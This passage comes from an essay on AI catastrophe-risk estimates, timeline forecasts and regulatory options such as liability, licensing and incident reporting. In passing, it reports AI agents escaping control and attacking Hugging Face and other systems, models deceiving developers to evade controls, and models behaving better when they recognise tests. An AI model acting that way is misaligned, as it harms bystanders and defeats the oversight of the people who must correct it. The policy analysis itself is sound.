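These figures include harms far short of extinction, so they are not estimates of extinction risk. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and a storm on the scale of Hurricane Katrina would exceed the financial threshold. The researchers first set that threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that in a year. The category also included outcomes such as a permanent authoritarian regime, which Bostrom would call existential. The experts may therefore have had very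 different outcomes in mind, from a year of very costly cybercrime to the end of democracy.

The 18 risks overlap heavily, so their probabilities can't simply be combined either. A single cyberattack, for example, might involve dangerous capabilities, weapons and competition. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely. Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate the combined probability, and they warn against inferring that it is high.

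The panel's members came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America, and 68% were men. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists among them professors, national policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers from banks and other large companies. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Between 34 and 163 members rated each risk, and 214 completed all three rounds.

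This group is broader than the one in the first table, but its members still work on AI risk. Some nominated themselves, and of the 826 people the researchers contacted directly or through colleagues, only 20% took part. Worried people may have been more willing to spend time on three rounds of questions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level, especially for risks with no historical precedent, such as misalignment.

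The experts agreed more about responsibility. They thought governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI had the greatest responsibility for reducing AI risks, and that users and the general public were the most exposed to them.

### Older forecasts of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about extinction in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included specialists in AI and other existential risks, and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Shendruk reports that individual estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group. The highest group median was 4.75%, from general experts on existential risk. The median was about 3% for AI specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters.

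That gap may exist because the specialists understood something the superforecasters missed, or because they chose their field when they were already worried. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, so their record doesn't show that they are good at predicting the next 80 years.

Tournament participants also estimated the risk of catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. According to Saeri and colleagues, the estimates for AI catastrophes by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the Delphi panel's. Much of the difference must come from the definition, since the tournament's threshold was 800 times the Delphi study's. The tournament took place before the release of GPT-4, and the Delphi study ended before the Hugging Face breach, so neither group had seen the evidence from 2026.

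Machine-learning researchers gave somewhat higher figures. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and the median estimate was 5% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When they asked other respondents about the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI, the median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording of the question probably affected the answers as much as the researchers' knowledge did. Shendruk quotes a warning from Grace and colleagues that "these experts are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask".

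### Shorter timelines

Estimates of when AI will become extremely capable changed sharply in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. It considered 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of their scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

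They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

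The change depends heavily on one report with a wide margin of error. The group's methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

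Unlike p(doom), these forecasts have a track record. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had reached about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's date for the full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates hardly changed in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, but by November the group thought it had forecast too slow a pace. These frequent revisions show that the forecasters are paying attention to the evidence, but they also make any single date a poor basis for planning.

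Shorter timelines affect risk estimates in two ways. The first is arithmetical. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 20% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within that time if it arrived. Their estimate of the ten-year risk is 10%. If they raise the first figure to 90%, the estimate rises to 18% because they now expect some of the danger sooner, even though they have learned nothing new about how dangerous superintelligence is.

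The other effect increases the total danger, because researchers would have less time to solve alignment and governments would have less time to pass laws or negotiate treaties. If the lost time raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 30%, the ten-year risk in the example would be 27%. Lifland and colleagues expect this effect to be large. They say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one.

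Mowshowitz distinguishes when AI will be able to do something from when it will change the physical world, when people will no longer be able to alter the outcome, when AI will visibly take over, and when everyone will be dead. The third of these, the point of no return, matters most for policy. He considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass that point in 2027.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

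Many people object to p(doom) altogether. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a percentage from a senior researcher implies both expertise and evidence that nobody has. Epidemiologists making predictions about COVID-19 could study earlier outbreaks and well-understood biology, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, thinks people should explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number.

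Shendruk makes a similar argument and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Estimates of the chance of dying in a plane crash rely on a century of aviation data, but extinction has no base rate, meaning no record of how often it happens in similar cases. She thinks averaging many guesses doesn't help, because it only combines baseless numbers into one. She cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no knowledge or models that make their hunches about extinction better than anyone else's.

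Some people who give these figures agree with much of this. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

The figures are also nearly impossible to test. Nobody would be left to check them if AI killed everyone. If humanity is still here in 2036, that won't show Hubinger's estimate was wrong, because he gave survival a chance of almost 90%. Survival is the more likely outcome even by Turner's estimate.

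The usual reply is that people have to make decisions even without a reliable number. A government that does nothing for lack of one is acting as if the risk were small, and it has no reliable number to support that either. Declining to state a probability makes that assumption harder to see and criticise. Gold grants that probabilities can help people compare their beliefs and revise them when they learn something new.

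Words alone can also mislead. Without a number, Christiano's "high risk" of takeover might have meant 5% or 90%. The number makes his belief clear, though it doesn't prove anything about AI. LeCun's comparison with nuclear war leaves his view much less clear, because people disagree about how likely nuclear war is.

Gold and Shendruk are right that these numbers aren't measurements, and news reports that treat them as findings mislead the public. Figures such as 99.99% are especially hard to defend, because nobody has enough evidence about an unprecedented event to distinguish that probability from 99% or even 90%. A rough range is more defensible, particularly if the person giving it says what event they mean, by when, and what would change their mind. Breaking the estimate into steps, as Carlsmith did, lets others criticize the reasoning even when each step is a guess. A person's forecasts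 of AI capabilities also help in judging their estimate, since someone who keeps misjudging what AI can do next year is less credible about the next ten years.

### How much regulation depends on the exact number

The exact number hardly matters when deciding whether to support inexpensive precautions such as security against theft, outside inspection of models and the reporting of dangerous incidents. People who put the risk at 1% or at 50% all have good reason to support them, because the expense is small compared with the loss of everyone alive. Gowers, who has no firm view of the risk, notes that reducing it by even 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. LeCun's view needn't lead to a different conclusion, since governments already work hard to prevent nuclear war.

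The risk of catastrophes short of extinction strengthens the case for such precautions. Saeri and colleagues say that under many risk-management frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" and require action. Even if the Delphi panel's estimate were ten times too high, the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone would still be about 2%.

The number matters more for measures that could do serious harm themselves. A worldwide halt to frontier development could delay medical advances and other benefits, and enforcing it might concentrate power in dangerous ways. A person could reasonably accept those downsides if they put the risk of extinction at one in three, but reject them if they put it at one in 10,000. Much of the dispute over prohibition is therefore about probability. But settling whether the risk is 20% or 50% probably wouldn't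 change many minds, because both are far higher than almost anyone would accept for a new technology.

The size of the risk also matters less than how much a law would reduce it. A law that cut the risk from 4% to 2% would do twice as much good as one that cut it from 50% to 49%. The Delphi study comes closest to estimating such a reduction. Its panel thought that pragmatic mitigations would nearly halve the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. However, Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the mitigations, so the experts may have imagined different ones, and the study didn't test whether any would work.

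This helps explain why people with similar estimates want different things. Amodei, who has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, runs a company that builds frontier models. Turner wants the leading companies to slow their largest training runs while smaller developers carry on, and Irving wants to pause AI development now. A p(doom) doesn't cover what would happen if one company or country stopped and its rivals kept going.

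## Why they want binding law and not voluntary restraint

A person can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and still oppose new laws, perhaps because they trust the companies to be careful or expect governments to make things worse. Existential-risk researchers who want binding law therefore need more than the danger itself. Most of them rely on some version of five further premises:

1. An AI company keeps the profits from a risky decision, while everyone alive shares the danger.
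2. Competition penalises a company that takes more care than its rivals.
3. Nobody can learn from an extinction, so the rules have to come first.
4. Governments need years to build institutions that can enforce such rules.
5. Companies have not reliably kept their voluntary promises.

### Private profit and shared danger

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A factory owner who pollutes a river keeps the profit while people downstream drink the water, so he pollutes more than he would if he had to pay for the damage. A company that builds a dangerous AI model is in a similar position, but the harm could fall on everyone on Earth.

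A rough calculation shows the scale. Regulators work out a value per life from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to escape a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used a higher figure, $14.2 million, for 2025. Now suppose that a new model has a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people:

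expected loss = 1% × 8.2 billion × $10 million = $820 trillion

A company's shareholders can lose at most the value of their shares. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put Anthropic's market value at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November. The table compares this value with the expected loss to the public. Its last column gives the extinction risk at which the two would be equal.

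| Value per life | Expected loss from a 1% risk | Multiple of Anthropic's value | Risk at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million | $1,164 trillion | 665 | 1 in 67,000 |
| $10 million | $820 trillion | 469 | 1 in 47,000 |
| $1 million | $82 trillion | 47 | 1 in 4,700 |

The $1 million row is included because American figures reflect American incomes. The $10 million row shouldn't be taken literally either, since $820 trillion is several times what the world produces in a year, and regulators use these values for small risks to some people, not for the loss of everyone. But the gap is too wide for any plausible correction to close. Legal liability can't close it either, because a company can't pay more than it has, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

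AI executives would die along with everyone else in an extinction, which gives them some reason to be careful. But if a life is valued at $10 million, a 1% chance of dying is equivalent to losing $100,000, a small sum for someone with a large stake in a trillion-dollar company. Many executives surely care about other people too, but societies don't usually rely on executives' consciences to protect the public.

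A more serious objection is that the calculation leaves out the benefits, which would also go mostly to outsiders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and no company would capture more than a fraction of the value. The externality argument therefore doesn't show that building advanced AI is wrong, but it does show that a company's profits are a poor guide to whether building it is right, and that someone who must count the costs and benefits to everyone should have a say.

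### How much the risk is worth spending on

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has estimated what a society should pay to reduce the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output (GDP) in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety, and the best division satisfies

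s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk of extinction. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Using cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, Jones gets about 1.8% of GDP.

Jones's fuller model assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which no amount of money could remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. On those assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best annual spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. These calculations give no weight to future generations.

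Jones's argument is weakest on how effective the spending would be, because nobody knows how much safety a trillion dollars would buy. He also assumes that AI will arrive, so his results don't bear on whether to ban it. He thinks the AI companies' actions have "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, a much milder measure than many existential-risk researchers want.

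Jones's results show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't have to justify large sacrifices to prevent every tiny risk of extinction. Critics object that almost any sacrifice seems justified when eight billion lives are at stake, since even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,200 expected deaths, and anyone can imagine a disaster with odds like that. But in 33% of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend was nothing, because the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it. He would also recommend spending nothing if the risk in his main example were 0.1% instead of 1%.

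The objection is much stronger against people who count trillions of possible future lives. Shulman and Thornley, who favour far more spending on preventing catastrophes, say that this argument "overshoots". It implies that people today should make extreme sacrifices for the sake of the future, so democratic governments can't base their policy on it. They think the ordinary value of present lives is enough to justify the spending. The case then depends on existential-risk researchers' probability estimates, which they should have to defend.

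### Why careful companies fall behind

Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, describes competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If two companies share a market worth 100 points and work at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one rushes, it gets 80 and the careful one gets 20. Each company that rushes also creates dangers, such as accidents and public anger, that take 20 points from each company.

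| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

Suppose two rival companies, A and B, each choose whether to rush or be careful. Whatever B does, A gains 10 points by rushing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and get 10 points each, when they could have had 50 each by being careful. Promising to be careful doesn't help, because each company still gains by breaking its promise. A fine of more than 10 points for rushing would make being careful the better choice for both, so a company could sensibly ask for a law that restricts its own work as long as the law also restricts its rival.

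Companies rush in this example because rushing wins each one 30 points of business and does it only 20 points of harm. If a company expected 40 points of harm, it would do better to be careful even while its rival rushed. So people who sincerely believe that rushing will kill them shouldn't need a law to make them careful. They may carry on because companies disagree about the danger and the least worried one sets the pace. They may also expect a rival to go ahead anyway, which is the reason Coxon gave for his colleagues' behaviour.

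In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analyse a race to build AI among any number of teams. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A low µ means that a team can gain more by cutting corners than by being skilful. Each team picks the safety level that suits it best, given what the others are doing. If there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is

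1 − µ / (e × n)

or zero when µ is at least e × n. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas with enmity at its maximum, e = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
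| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More rivals mean more danger in all of these cases, but not when skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Halving it in the top row, where µ = 1, cuts the risk from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five.

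In the model, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's skill is public, for example, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. AI companies now publish their test results and follow one another closely, and many proposed laws would make them disclose more. If the model is right, disclosure rules could make the race more dangerous unless governments also limit how the companies race.

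The percentages aren't forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, in which any team can be completely safe if it is willing to go slower. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, going slower won't make a team completely safe, and even a company with no rivals could cause a disaster.

Competition may also reward care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", though he agrees that the race to the bottom is real. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced that it had delayed its next model. One morning's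 trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish caution.

### Rules before the first disaster

Existential-risk researchers want the rules in place beforehand because no one can learn from an accident that leaves no survivors. Jones mentions that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible.

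An example shows why. Suppose that a technology is worth 100 points if it is safe, but has a 5% chance of being unsafe, in which case it costs 1,000. Building it now is worth, on average,

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

Suppose too that waiting would use up 10 of the 100 points but reveal whether the technology is safe. People would then build it only if it was safe, and the average result would be 0.95 × 90, or 85.5. Waiting is better even though building now was already worthwhile. If people could instead recall an unsafe version after they had lost only 20 points, building now would be worth 94, and waiting would be a mistake.

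The argument also fails if people learn nothing while they wait, because waiting would then be worth only 35.5, less than building immediately. Anyone who proposes a delay on these grounds therefore needs to say what researchers would do with the time and why they could expect to succeed.

A common objection is that a precautionary rule against every conceivable irreversible disaster would forbid almost any action. It would forbid both building AI and halting it, because deaths from diseases that AI could have cured are also irreversible. Jones's earlier work supports part of this objection. He found that if AI reduces ordinary mortality, society may have good reason to accept a fairly large one-time risk of extinction.

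The best reply is to compare the harms instead of applying a blanket rule. People can end a delay if it turns out to be a mistake, but they can't reverse extinction. An extension of Jones's earlier model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of pausing to work on safety, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. Without that option, people must choose between AI with its present dangers and no advanced AI at all.

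Smaller failures can still prompt better rules. According to Scribner, OpenAI rewrote its safety rules and added stronger monitoring and security after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate that attack, isn't sure there will be another warning as clear before it is too late. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, quotes her as saying that future groups of rogue agents could cover their tracks better and that companies "could paper over these problems". Her worry about companies supports a modest law requiring them to report such incidents, whether or not one favors a ban.

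### How long institutions take to build

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares AI and politics to the scene in *The Lord of the Rings* where two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, who takes a whole day to greet another tree. A regulator needs a law that gives it powers, staff who understand the technology, tests that work and enough experience to use them well. The Future of Life Institute asked for dedicated AI regulators in March 2023. The United States still had no mandatory national framework in September 2026, which Scribner attributes partly to the slowness of politics.

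In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. If they are right, a government that waits for proof before it starts hiring inspectors will not have them in time.

Legislators who act early may regulate the wrong thing, and they may take years to drop a bad measure that a company could drop quickly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to train models that predict text better than an agreed limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but they point out that developers could cheat. For instance, a very capable model that never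 used the letter "Z" would predict ordinary text poorly and so look weaker than it was.

It makes sense for legislation to first give a regulator legal powers and expert staff, then let it set and revise the technical limits. Governments can act quickly when they have the powers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, then let one return in a limited form after the company added safeguards. An official could do that within days, but knowing when to do it takes expertise, which is much slower to build.

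### The record of voluntary promises

Companies have changed some of their most important safety promises when they became hard to keep. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. It weakened that commitment in February 2026, partly because, it argued, the world could be less safe if one careful company stopped while others went ahead. That may well be true, but it is the same reasoning as in the payoff table, and any company could use it to justify abandoning a safety promise.

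Both companies also slowed some of their work in the summer of 2026 after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, then resumed once they had added safeguards. They may have been right to resume, but each company decided for itself what counted as safe enough, and its rivals had no way to know when it would start again. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were a good first step, but the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

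Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. A company can restrain itself when it wants to, but the case for law is that competitors and the public can't count on companies to do so.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

The strongest recent counterexample is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model, which Amodei announced on 30 November 2026. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that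 Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Rojas (2026) reports, in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from improving its models' abilities to projects such as alignment.

Anthropic paused pretraining voluntarily, less than two weeks after selling shares to the public. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This real commercial sacrifice counts against the claim that competition makes voluntary restraint impossible.

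The six-week delay seems to have a much smaller effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers are still working and can use its existing models to help them.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop better ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such waiting periods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) examines a limit on the share of computing power that companies spend on improving their models. The table compares the estimates.

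| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research (Lifland), or 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| A 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| A 15% limit on computing power for improving models, from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

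These figures are less independent than they look, because Gould and Bostock used a model built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland, Larsen and Dean work. That group wants development to stop as soon as possible. The figures also measure only time, and the delay could be worth far more than two or three days if Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model.

Anthropic's own proposals suggest that a company acting alone will do less than it wants the law to require. Amodei wants a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one his company has adopted. The gap is understandable, since a long wait hurts a company much more when its rivals don't have to wait too, but Amodei himself uses this as an argument for a law. One of his five proposed principles for legislation is compulsory testing by government agencies or by outside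 organisations that they license.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A leader has less to lose from a slowdown than a company trying to catch up, so Anthropic's willingness to wait is weak evidence of what a company in third place would do.

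### Whether governments would do better

Governments fail too. Officials may not understand the technology, companies may shape the rules to suit themselves, and a government with the power to block any AI model could use it to punish firms it dislikes. Amodei wants governments to be able to stop the release of a model and its use inside a company, but only through a defined procedure that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He sees "many huge problems" with giving governments this power, but supports it because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own.

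Officials' mistakes don't show that executives with a trillion dollars at stake would make fewer. But the risk of official mistakes does matter for the choice of law. A duty to report incidents does little damage if officials handle it badly, whereas a power to decide who may build advanced AI could do a great deal. The greater the power, the stronger the case for judicial review, published reasons and an expiry date.

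National governments also have an externality. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so in the example of a 1% extinction risk, a government that cared only about Americans would count about $33 trillion of the $820 trillion loss. That is still nearly 19 times Anthropic's market value, so even a selfish government has much more reason for caution than the company does. But it would ignore 96% of the expected deaths, and it might expect the country that builds superintelligence first to gain power over all the others. Governments can then face the same dilemma as the two companies in the payoff table, with no higher authority to fine those that rush.

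## Rules that would let frontier development continue

Many existential-risk researchers who distrust companies' voluntary promises want laws that would let companies keep building frontier models if they met conditions set by others, but they do not ask for a halt. Caps on training compute, moratoria and treaties go further than such laws.

Such a law is strong if it binds companies, applies before anyone is harmed, requires someone outside the company to check the facts, and lets a regulator block a product. Medicines regulation meets all four conditions: a drug company must run trials before it sells a new medicine, and officials study the results and can refuse approval. TechTarget, a technology news site, points out that aviation and nuclear power also have compulsory safety testing, and that AI has no comparable system.

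In September 2026 a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm wrote to the US Senate. In the letter, on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition called for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. It didn't explicitly ask for a power to refuse a model, though enforceable standards might amount to one.

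### Disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers

The mildest laws require a company to publish its safety plan, usually called a frontier AI framework. The plan sets out which dangers the company tests for, which results would make it act, and how it protects its model weights from theft. Disclosure helps most against dangers that depend on secrecy, such as a small group keeping a powerful model for itself, but only if it covers models that the company uses internally. Its main weakness is that the company decides what to promise, so it could obey the law by publishing a plan with weak limits and following it.

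Incident reporting gives officials evidence of what went wrong. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. OpenAI's agents began escaping in May 2026, two months before they attacked Hugging Face, so a 72-hour rule might have alerted officials before the attack. But the state laws mostly count an incident only if it causes harm, such as injury or property loss, which could exclude an escape that damages nothing. The laws make an exception for models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

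A company also writes its own incident report and may leave out the worst details. LawAI, a legal research institute, therefore wants officials to have the power to investigate serious incidents themselves.

Whistleblower protections help employees report problems that a company would rather not disclose. Illinois has the most detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers there must let staff raise concerns anonymously, give those staff monthly updates, and send directors a quarterly summary. Such rules might let a worried researcher alert the authorities without resigning, as Coxon did, but they don't help if nobody inside the company has noticed the problem.

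### Compulsory outside testing

"Auditing" can mean a compliance audit, which checks whether a company did what it promised, or a model evaluation, which checks whether the model is dangerous. A company can pass a compliance audit with a model that would fail an evaluation.

Outside evaluation is aimed mainly at misuse and at takeover by misaligned AI. Testers can measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon, or how often it attacks bystanders. But even a perfect score proves less than it seems to. If a model behaves well in all of *n* tests, the highest rate of bad behaviour, *p*, that is still reasonably consistent with the result satisfies

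(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If a model passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent doing a million tasks a day would misbehave about 3,000 times a day. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better because it recognises them. Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on the second assumption.

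Testers also have a reason to be lenient if the company they test chooses and pays them, as credit-rating agencies did when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator can reduce this conflict of interest by licensing testers or assigning them to companies.

### Liability and near misses

Under liability law, a company has to pay for harm after causing it. The prospect of paying can lead the company to prevent harm without an official telling it how, which is useful when the company understands its technology better than any regulator.

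Legal liability can't deter a company from risking extinction, because the company would never have to pay for it. A model with a 1% chance of killing everyone would have the same expected legal costs as a model with no such risk, if both were equally likely to cause smaller accidents.

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to charge for that risk early. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that a company can pay for, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the much larger harm that the same behaviour risked. Suppose a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage that nobody could pay for, and a one-in-ten chance of causing a related near miss. The punitive damages for a near miss would be

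(1/100,000 × $100 trillion) ÷ 1/10 = $10 billion

The company now faces an expected bill of $1 billion. If a precaution would halve both risks, the bill would fall to $500 million, so it would make sense to spend up to $500 million on the precaution.

The scheme works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of a near miss were one in 1,000, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which would bankrupt almost any company. Weil concedes that the scheme wouldn't sufficiently deter catastrophes that are unlikely to produce near misses first, and an AI that hid its aims until it could win might cause one of these. Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the best way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

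American courts are another obstacle. They rarely uphold punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation, and a $10 billion award for a near miss that did $20 million of damage would be 500 times the compensation. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which experts disagree about.

Weil's wider plan, outlined in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. The company would also have to buy more insurance as its models became more dangerous, which would give insurers a reason to inspect it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that liability should only fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. But that view seems right for extinction, since liability is weakest for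 the most damaging outcomes.

The Hugging Face breach may become an early test. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the breach, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously.

### Licensing, from application to refusal

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to train or use a frontier model. Licensing applies to the same scenarios as testing, but the company has to show that the model is safe enough and must wait until it can.

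A company applies to train a new model and describes the planned training run, its security and the dangerous abilities it expects the model to have. The regulator approves the training on condition that outside testers examine the model halfway through and that nobody uses it for other work before a second approval. At the halfway point, the testers find that the model is better at hacking than expected. The regulator lets training continue after the company strengthens its defences against theft.

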